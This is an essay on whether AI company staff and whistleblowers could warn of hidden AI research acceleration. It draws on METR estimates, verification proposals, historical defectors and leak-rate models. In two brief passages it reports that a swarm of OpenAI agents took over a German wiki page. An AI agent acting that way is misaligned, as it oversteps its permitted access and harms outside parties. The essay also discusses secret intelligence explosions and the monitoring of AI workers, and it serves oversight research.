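# Employees and whistleblowers as early warning of hidden AI acceleration

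## Hidden AI acceleration and what company staff can see

Hidden acceleration is a large increase in the pace of a company's AI research that outsiders, including government, do not know about. AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. If this made research several times faster and a company kept quiet about it, governments and the public might find out only when a much more capable model appeared. The company's employees and contractors are closest to the evidence. How much outsiders can rely on them for a warning depends on what they can see, how they interpret it and what happens when they speak up.

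### How research could speed up out of sight

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. It divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Automation can be well advanced in one phase when it has barely begun in another.

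The models that do this work are in internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define the term as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that a company both sells and uses for its own research. It is more useful to define internal deployment as a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Stix and colleagues expect companies to have the most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. They argue that AI researchers are the scarcest labour these companies have, so a company that automates their work pulls further ahead of its rivals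 and gains a reason to keep its best systems to itself.

The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion: fast, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI software without needing many more chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips might use its models to find a way to train or run AI with less compute. The same chips could then support a better model, or twice as many copies of the existing one. The extra copies would do more research and find the next improvement. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose one improvement doubles the research the company can do with its chips. If the next improvement of equal size takes less than twice as much research, it arrives sooner than the last one, and the gaps between improvements keep shrinking. If it takes more than twice as much, the gaps grow and progress slows.

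A shortage of chips could still slow research, because both human and AI researchers need them to run experiments. OpenAI says computing power may become a more important limit as other obstacles are removed. For now, evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests otherwise. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the nonprofit evaluator METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop research from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

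Outsiders mostly follow AI progress through signs such as chip sales, new data centres, electricity demand and released models. A company can get more research out of chips it already owns without changing any of these. It can also move chips from one use to another with little change in the total. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 per cent. Increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total hardly changed, and the public knows this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

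### How far automation had gone by December 2026

METR's main public measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon will grow tenfold each year.

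A horizon of a work week does not mean that a model can work alone for a week or replace a researcher. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and that the tasks are tidier than most real work. The rate at which horizons grow is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

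AI models' judgement lags behind their other abilities. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To automate research fully, models would have to do this kind of deciding and designing themselves.

The companies' own figures show the same unevenness. Until June 2026 OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this research output, which goes further than the data, because the figure counts running time. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents produced, and a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful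 four-to-eight-hour tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November the agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided but failed 75 per cent of one class of complex coding tasks.

METR has made an outside estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. Its staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. These details come from Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The same calculation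 gave only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much shorter horizons in data that OpenAI and Google have released about real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, he calculates, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts that treat the chart as a measure of unsupervised research. It is a weaker objection to a doubling of pace, since agents that often fail at long tasks can still save a great deal of time if people can catch the failures with little effort.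 Naam used little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic had not released comparable figures.

METR's visit also revealed a small case of outsiders knowing less than insiders. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the effect of AI on its research speed as large but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two times in a fuller version that METR was allowed to read, and considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

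The difference in wording was slight, but the November estimate greatly changed informed outsiders' forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of a forecasting group whose most bullish member had given even odds that, before 2029, a company would prefer AI to its entire human research staff. After METR's publication, all the group's members expected this to happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. For about three months, then, people inside Anthropic had information that would have shifted expert forecasts by a year or more.

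### What staff see, and which staff see it

First, staff know what unreleased models can do, which matters to any estimate of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old speed, but this argument fails once internal models are included.

The second is how much of the research AI does. Staff can see some of this in usage logs and some just by being in the office. At OpenAI, traffic fell in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

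Staff may also know how the company divides its computing power between research and customers. A shift towards internal use can signal that automation is accelerating, so Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the split. They concede that disclosure could reveal a company's strategy and push competitors to speed up.

Finally, staff know when the company has finished a model but not released it. Outsiders who see no release cannot tell whether the model is unfinished, unsafe or in use for research inside the company.

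No one can see all of this from a single job. We can only infer what each job reveals from the work it involves, and companies differ in how much they let staff see.

| Job | Likely to see | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | What unreleased models can do; how much of the team's own work agents perform | Other teams' results; the company-wide division of computing power |
| Infrastructure engineer | How many chips serve training, internal agents and customers, and any sudden change | What the work on those chips achieves |
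| Safety evaluator | A model's abilities and failures before release; sometimes the reason for a delay | How heavily research teams use the model afterwards |
| Finance employee | Spending on chips and staff; income lost to a late release | The technical meaning of the spending |
| Executive | Summaries of all of these; the decisions on release | Detail that the summaries smooth over |

Researchers and infrastructure engineers have the clearest evidence of a speed-up, but each tends to see only part of it. Executives see all of it and also decide whether to keep the speed-up secret.

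### Ways the information can get out

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a company's AI work. A whistleblower is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever the motive. A whistleblower may leak information, for example by sending internal usage logs to a newspaper to raise an alarm, or may take a concern to the board without leaking anything. Leaks also include disclosures that aren't meant as warnings, such as an engineer telling a friend a launch date.

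A resignation statement is a departing employee's public explanation for leaving. It may express alarm without revealing confidential facts, which lowers the author's legal risk but leaves readers with little to check.

An authorised disclosure has the company's approval. Examples include OpenAI's figures on agent use and an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on the same day, arguing that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Authorised disclosures can draw on the best data, but the company chooses what goes into them. Kahn reports that, days before those two posts appeared, evidence emerged that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page.

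### The chain a warning must pass

An insider's warning can change something only if five steps succeed in order. The percentages below are invented to show how the steps combine. Each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did.

1. Someone knows (90 per cent). At least one person who might object must hold the evidence. Compartmentalization, which limits each person's knowledge to what that person's own task requires, works against this, and automation may leave fewer people in the know.
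2. That person recognises what it means (70 per cent). This is harder than it sounds. Even after the eleven-week assessment, both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.
3. The person speaks (60 per cent), despite whatever it may cost in money, career or friendships.
4. Someone able to act believes the warning (70 per cent). Mowshowitz complains that people with inside information had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up, yet many observers were still surprised when METR put a number on it. One safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.
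5. The warning arrives in time (70 per cent). At twice the old pace, a six-month delay costs a year's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

Each step is more likely than not to happen, but the chance that all five happen and the warning gets through is only about 19 per cent (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7). Improving a single step has a limited effect. If better protection raised the chance of speaking from 60 to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise to about 28 per cent.

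The steps affect one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate each separately and multiply the estimates. A very steep speed-up is easier to recognise but leaves less time to respond. Senior staff understand more and are taken more seriously by outsiders, but they may also have more to lose. An employee who waits to collect documents is easier to believe but comes forward later. A second person who comes forward makes the first more credible, which may persuade a third to do the same.

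## The view that staff are the best early warning

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It remains the best-known statement of the case for relying on staff. Eleven of the signers worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

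The signers argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are. In mid-2024 the companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers did not trust the companies' special governance structures to make up for that. As long as governments could not oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Yet confidentiality agreements allowed staff to raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

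The letter asked companies for four commitments. A company would not use contracts to stop people criticising it over risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). It would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would let staff voice concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. Finally, it would not retaliate against people who released confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. The signers accepted that once a good anonymous channel existed, people should try it first.

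The letter does not mention hidden acceleration, and its exception for trade secrets would make such acceleration harder to report. The best evidence of a speed-up is a new training method, an unreleased model's test results or the division of computing power between teams, and a company could call any of these a trade secret. A researcher who wanted to publish such evidence would have to rely on the fourth commitment, which would mean losing time trying the other routes first.

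Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from late 2025, extended the argument to internal deployment. It argued that staff are vital to spotting serious dangers because these could emerge long before a company releases a model. It also said whistleblowing was probably the only way for regulators and the public to learn whether companies apply their voluntary safety standards. That is less true since METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic in 2026, which gave outsiders another means of access but depended on the company's consent.

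Critics of the 2024 letter noted that its signers revealed little. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer acknowledged that the signers' contracts might explain why the charges felt so thin. The letter is good evidence that some staff wanted to warn the public and felt unable to, but much weaker evidence that they knew of dangers outsiders had missed.

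### Why research is hard to see from outside

Arms-control researchers have reached a similar view by asking how one country could check that another was keeping an agreement to limit AI. Large data centres are fairly easy to find because they need buildings, electricity and many chips, but research can get by with much less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers came up with about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

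People are easier to count than chips. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and their skills are rare. A government that cannot find a covert project's chips can still list the people who might be using them, and talk to those people and their colleagues. Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect such a project.

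This conclusion applies only partly to hidden acceleration. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project to advance the most capable AI eventually needs more chips, which makes it easier to detect. More importantly, Scher has in mind projects whose existence is unknown, whereas hidden acceleration would take place at a well-known company with visible data centres, and only its pace would be secret. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks, such as using AI to review a company's code and monitor what its models are working on. Scher's ranking would therefore put staff behind automated checks in this case. But these checks require inspectors to have access to the company's code and computing logs, and staff become more important where inspectors lack it.

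*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, bases its case on the size of the workforce, because large groups of people find it hard to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably omit many others who would notice some violations, such as data-centre and product staff.

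The chance that someone speaks up rises with the number of people who could. If each of *n* people independently has the same probability *p* of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent chance for each person, that is 94 per cent for 287 people and 18 per cent for 20. The individual probability matters as much as the headcount. If it falls to 0.1 per cent, the chance that any of the 287 speaks up drops to 25 per cent. Colleagues also do not decide independently. They have signed similar contracts, own shares in the same company and hear the same reassurances from its leaders, so whatever keeps one of them quiet may well keep the rest quiet too.

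Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They do not claim that staff are the most reliable source, and they say it is unclear how well the human layers would work, because a violator could confine the work to a small group of vetted and closely watched employees. The human layers appeal mainly because governments could set them up quickly, whereas the technical layers need hardware and software that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested.

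### How a protected channel would work

Encrypted messages offer little protection to people whose office is under video surveillance or whose computer has been compromised. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to meet the verifier, the body that checks compliance, in person. They designed their scheme for states that do not trust one another. Applied to a company, it would work roughly like this:

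1. The company and the verifier agree on what staff may be asked and what they may reveal. Staff may describe a violation but may not hand over models, data or code.
2. The company declares what it has been doing. Its declarations might include training code and the division of computing power between projects.
3. The company regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. Every visit lasts the same length of time, so the company cannot tell who had something to report.
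4. The verifier checks that the company has sent the right people. It can look at their publications and social media, and test whether they know what someone in their job should know.
5. Each employee reads the declarations that concern their own work, on a screen that neither the company's representative nor the verifier's can see, and tells the verifier if anything is false.

The fifth step partly addresses compartmentalization. An infrastructure engineer may not know whether research has sped up. But if the company declares that research uses a fifth of its chips, and the engineer knows of one research cluster with more than that share, the engineer can report that the declaration is false.

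Inspectors could also interview staff during the same visits, and people may give a violation away without meaning to, for example by contradicting one another. Scher points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher includes research on better lie detection among the options, while Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because it could be abused. Scher also suggests asking five or more employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent violator.

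Both papers propose rewarding people who come forward. Scher would model the rewards on the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues suggest discouraging false accusations by paying only for claims that someone else can confirm. Both papers also propose asylum for whistleblowers, which Scher would extend to their families.

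Some of this would work poorly at a company that is simply doing research very fast. The SEC pays its rewards out of penalties, so it would have nothing to pay if the company had broken no rule. Asylum could decide whether a scientist in a secret state project comes forward, but it means little to most engineers in San Francisco. Staff can check declarations only if the company has to make some. Without them, staff would have to prove that the pace of research has changed, which is much harder than exposing a false statement about it.

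### What insiders revealed about secret weapons programmes

Governments have hidden projects much larger than an AI research group, and insiders have exposed several of them. The best-documented case is Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Its centre at Dimona employed about 2,700 people, of whom only about 150 worked in the underground plant that extracted plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician there from 1976 to 1985, secretly took about sixty photographs of the site.

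The Sunday Times' *Revealed* (1986) set out Vanunu's evidence after reporters had questioned him for four weeks and nuclear scientists had checked his account. The scientists calculated that Israel had built between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, ten times the previous estimate. By then Israel had kept the plutonium plant hidden for two decades. Israeli agents kidnapped Vanunu before the story appeared, and a court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

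There were warnings about Israel's nuclear programme long before Vanunu's. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) traces the earliest known American report to the summer of 1960, when an American businessman told US diplomats about a reactor he had heard of from an Israeli oil executive. Israel had secretly committed itself to the programme more than five years earlier and had begun digging at the site at least two years earlier. That September, as they flew near the site in a helicopter, an Israeli official assured the US ambassador that it was a textile plant. By December, American intelligence had concluded that one major purpose of the site was to produce plutonium for weapons.

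Even so, Burr and Cohen (2024) found in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* that later US intelligence reports treated the question of a plutonium extraction plant as unsettled until the late 1960s. In a 1974 estimate posted by the National Security Archive, the US judged that Israel had a small number of nuclear weapons. In 1986, Vanunu revealed the scale of the programme and many technical details. *Israel's nuclear ambiguity* also notes that, unlike earlier information, his came from a source the public could identify.

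One of the most important published figures, the newspaper's 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, was probably too high. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, report broad agreement that Vanunu's information was genuine, but they think the true rate was about half that. Vanunu had described liquid flowing through the plant at 20.9 litres an hour, with about 0.175 grams of plutonium in each litre, which gives about 21 kilograms over 242 days of continuous operation. The higher figure matches the number of finished plutonium pieces that he said the plant made each week. Without Vanunu knowing, Israel may have made some of those pieces by recasting old plutonium for new weapons. An AI engineer could make a similar mistake by counting experiments or running agents without knowing how many of them repeat earlier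 work.

In the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that secretly worked on them. According to Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, it employed about 30,000 people at its peak. Western governments had suspected a weapons programme for years, particularly after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but they badly underestimated its size and did not understand that civilian institutes were central to it. They learned this only in 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and described how the whole organisation worked.

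Iraq kept its biological weapons programme at least partly hidden for about ten years from the mid-1980s, the last four under United Nations inspection. The programme made roughly 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax. Inspectors had already found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making the agents but denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraq's government expected him to talk, and it soon admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and led inspectors to a large store of documents on a chicken farm. Much of the new information therefore came from officials who feared what an insider might say. Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had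 destroyed its banned weapons in 1991. He was largely correct, but in 2002 American officials still cited his defection as a reason to doubt that Iraq had disarmed.

These cases give reason to expect that staff will provide good confirmation of a hidden programme, but weaker reason than is usually assumed to expect an early alarm from them. In each case, outsiders had grounds for suspicion before the famous insider spoke: a businessman's remark, an outbreak of disease, a set of import records. The insiders were much better at showing how large the programme was and how it worked. That would be very valuable if AI acceleration were hidden, because outsiders may already suspect that research is speeding up but not know by how much.

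Biopreparat also shows that a large workforce can produce far fewer warnings than one would expect from simple arithmetic. If only 10,000 of its staff had known enough to raise the alarm, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any given year, Western governments should have heard from about fifteen people before Pasechnik. Either the real chance was much lower, or far fewer staff knew what they were working on, just as most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that Soviet scientists lived behind closed borders and risked prison or worse, while an AI researcher can resign and call a journalist the same afternoon. But that reply depends mainly on the freedom of AI staff to talk, rather than on how many of them there are.

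Another problem with reasoning from past exposures is that we know only about the programmes that someone exposed. If others have stayed secret, the record makes insiders look more reliable than they are. The record also understates insiders' role somewhat, because intelligence agencies protect their sources and may never reveal that an insider tipped them off. We can't work out what share of secret programmes insiders expose from the known cases alone, because nobody knows how many programmes there were.

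### What corporate fraud adds

Workplace fraud provides many more cases. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 per cent of the tips.

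Multiplying the two figures suggests that tips from known employees exposed about 24 per cent of the frauds. The share could be nearer 30 per cent if most of the anonymous tips also came from staff. That is more than any other single method exposed, but well short of a majority.

Tips were slower than some other methods at exposing fraud. Frauds uncovered by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with 7 months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring and 6 months for those caught by surveillance. Protected channels may speed up detection, since frauds typically lasted 11 months at organisations with a formal way to report them and 17 months at organisations without one. However, organisations that set up hotlines probably also have better controls of other kinds.

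The comparison with AI is imperfect because occupational fraud, as ACFE defines it, means enriching oneself by misusing an employer's resources. The employer is the victim and usually wants to hear about it, and whistleblowers most often tell their direct supervisor. In a case of hidden acceleration, the employer would be keeping the secret, and the supervisor might be helping. Fraud committed by companies themselves is a closer parallel, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed only about a sixth of such cases at large American firms.

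The second weakness is that fast research, unlike fraud, has no legal definition. An accountant who finds a fake invoice knows that someone has done something wrong, but a researcher whose team finishes a year's work in four months may just be proud of it. No law sets a speed above which progress should be reported, so each employee has to decide alone, and colleagues looking at the same evidence may disagree. A company could help by setting a threshold in advance and telling its staff, but they might still be unsure, as METR was about Anthropic's early warning threshold.

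## The view that automation shrinks the group who could warn

How well staff can warn of hidden AI acceleration depends heavily on how many of them know about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, argues that automation could remove this safeguard. If AI systems do most of the research, a company could run an enormous project that only a few people understand. The post calls a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

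The post is openly speculative and concerns the extreme case in which AI surpasses human ability in every important field within months. The argument is weaker if the pace of research only doubles, because a company would probably still employ most of its researchers at that point.

### Why a company might want secrecy

When the post appeared, AI companies rarely had internal models much better than the ones they sold. The author expects this to change once a model can do research, because a company would then gain more from using the model than from selling it. Publicity would also become more dangerous, because rivals who learned of the speed-up might race harder, and public alarm might lead the government to slow the company down or take it over. The company would also have reason to tighten security, since a foreign state that stole the model could start its own intelligence explosion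 if it had enough chips to run it.

In another version, the government is a partner and also wants secrecy, as it usually does with large military projects. An employee of a company that is hiding its work from the government can warn officials. If some officials already know, the employee has to find others who don't, and may have to disclose classified information to warn them.

The post also suggests three reasons why companies weren't already working in secret: founders enjoyed releasing products, a famous product attracted recruits, and investors wanted to see users and revenue. Automation would weaken the second reason, since a company that can delegate research to AI needs fewer recruits. Since the post appeared, OpenAI's figures on its agents and METR's visit to Anthropic have let outsiders see some of the work. The companies chose what to disclose, but that is much less secretive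 than hiding a whole programme.

### How AI workers make secrecy cheaper

One thought experiment involves a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who cannot leave the site for years, takes regular lie-detector tests and knows that someone is listening to every conversation. News from other parts of the project may also be false. Few organisations could treat people this way without losing most of their good researchers, and in a free country it would be illegal.

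Similar measures have few drawbacks when the workers are AIs. A company can record everything an AI agent reads and writes, erase its memory after each task and decide what it may connect to. It does not have to worry about the agent's rights or the agent resigning. The author imagines a very small team of research scientists directing thousands of AI workers organised into hierarchies. The company could move its other researchers to less sensitive projects. It could also use AI to monitor its remaining staff and limit what each team knows, while AI assistants gave people the particular facts they needed for their work.

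Compartmentalization normally slows research down. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that secrecy had held back the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. But if an AI assistant can pass a useful result from one team to another without revealing where it came from, the company can keep people uninformed with less delay to its research.

One weakness of the argument is that complete monitoring of AI workers creates a complete record of what they did. A company that replaces 500 researchers with agents loses 500 witnesses but gains a detailed log of the research, and one person with access to the log could reveal more than any of the 500 could have. The company could delete the log, but it would then struggle to find out why an experiment failed or whether its agents had misbehaved.

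The post also assumes that AI workers stay where the company puts them. OpenAI agents took over a German wiki page, and agents that stray like this could reveal a secret project without intending to.

### The objections and the replies

The author lists five reasons to doubt that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret, and considers all of them reasonable but none decisive. One is the size of the workforce, which the argument about AI workers is meant to answer. The others concern money, customers, chips and foreign spies.

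Raising money is easier in public. The post estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. Private investors have funded projects of that size, and OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could also keep selling weaker models, or give limited access to better ones to firms such as quantitative traders, which profit greatly from extra brainpower. A government could fund the whole project, but some officials would then learn about it. Private funding has a similar drawback, because people who invest tens of billions of dollars are likely to ask what they are paying for.

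Training may depend on feedback from customers, which would force a company to release models close to its best. The post has no direct answer to this, and selling weaker models solves only part of the problem. The author expects companies to build most of the data centres before the explosion starts, which addresses the demand for chips and electricity. From outside, a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs internal agents.

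The last objection is that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out anyway, which would leave the government with less reason to support a covert project. The post contains no separate reply to this. Even if the objection is right, the public might still not find out, because an agency that had penetrated an American AI company would want to protect its source and would have no obvious reason to tell American voters.

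One reader of the post doubted that there would be a sudden jump, and expected competition from cheap models to reduce the value of a secret lead. The author replied that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside. If research accelerates while the company keeps releasing models on the same schedule, each release will be a bigger improvement than the last. Outsiders would then have a clue that didn't depend on employees, but it would come late, and a company could remove it by holding back its best models.

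### The arithmetic of leaks

A simple model can include time as well as headcount. Suppose *N* people know a secret for *t* years, and each has the same chance *p* of disclosing it each year. The expected number of disclosures is *pNt*. If people act independently, the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − e^(−*pNt*), where e is about 2.718.

With *p* at 1 per cent, 1,000 people who must keep a secret for a year would produce an expected ten disclosures, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9 per cent. If 30 people must keep it for half a year, the expected number is 0.15 and the chance is about 14 per cent. Automation lowers the chance of a disclosure by reducing both the number of people and the time they must stay quiet. To make a disclosure as likely as in the larger group, each of the 30 would have to be about 67 times as willing to talk.

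The figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real one from three secrets that insiders exposed:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as possible sources.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972, about 25 years after penicillin had become an effective treatment. Grimes counted 6,700 people.
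- Faulty forensic work at the FBI, which Frederic Whitehurst exposed after about six years. Grimes counted 500 people.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the date it did, and calculated the lowest *p* consistent with that. The results were about 1 in 244,000 a year for PRISM, much the same for Tuskegee and about 1 in 4,100 for the FBI. The simple formula gives very different answers with these rates than with a rate of 1 per cent.

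| Chance that each person discloses in a year | 1,000 people, one year | 30 people, half a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (illustration) | above 99.9% | 14% |
| 1 in 4,100 (FBI) | 22% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 244,000 (PRISM) | 0.4% | 0.006% |

At the leak rates Grimes estimated, even 1,000 informed people would probably keep a secret for a year. This counts against the view that staff are the best early warning, whether or not automation shrinks the group. Grimes's conclusion that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more soon fail seems to contradict this, but the paper is about claims such as a faked moon landing, which would need hundreds of thousands of people to stay silent for decades. An AI company might only need to keep quiet for a few months.

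### How far to trust the estimates

Hagen (2022), the most thorough critic of Grimes's model, objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes used only three secrets, which had little in common and had all come out, so the true rate of disclosure may be lower than these cases suggest.

Hagen's other main objection implies instead that the rates are too low, because Grimes counted everyone who worked at an institution, though few of them can have known the secret. If only 300 of the NSA's staff had known about PRISM, the same method would give a rate 100 times higher, or about 1 in 2,400 a year. Grimes acknowledges that the headcounts are too large and says he did this deliberately to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. The fitted rates are therefore poor predictions of what an informed AI researcher would do. They can support a claim that secrets kept by very large groups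 get out, but not a claim that secrets kept by small groups are safe.

The philosopher M Dentith noticed that none of the three men had taken part in the wrongdoing he exposed. Whitehurst reported other people's bad science, and Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through a job elsewhere in the health service. Hagen answers that they were still insiders at the institutions concerned. At an AI company, then, an infrastructure engineer or an accountant who notices something odd could raise the alarm, as could the 30 people directing the research. The company would have to keep the secret from its own staff as well as from the public.

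The equation itself has a fault that matters for large groups. Grimes calculates the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, then uses it as the average number of leaks in a year. That average can therefore never exceed one, however many people know. At a rate of 1 per cent, the equation gives a 63 per cent chance of a leak in a year among 1,000 people, while the simple formula gives more than 99.9 per cent. For 30 people over half a year, the results are close, at 12 and 14 per cent.

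The estimate also depends on the unit of time. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes (2021) applied the individual rate per week and found that a plot involving about 887,000 drug-company staff would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 45 weeks. If almost the same rate is applied per year, as in the 2016 paper, the same plot would last about three years.

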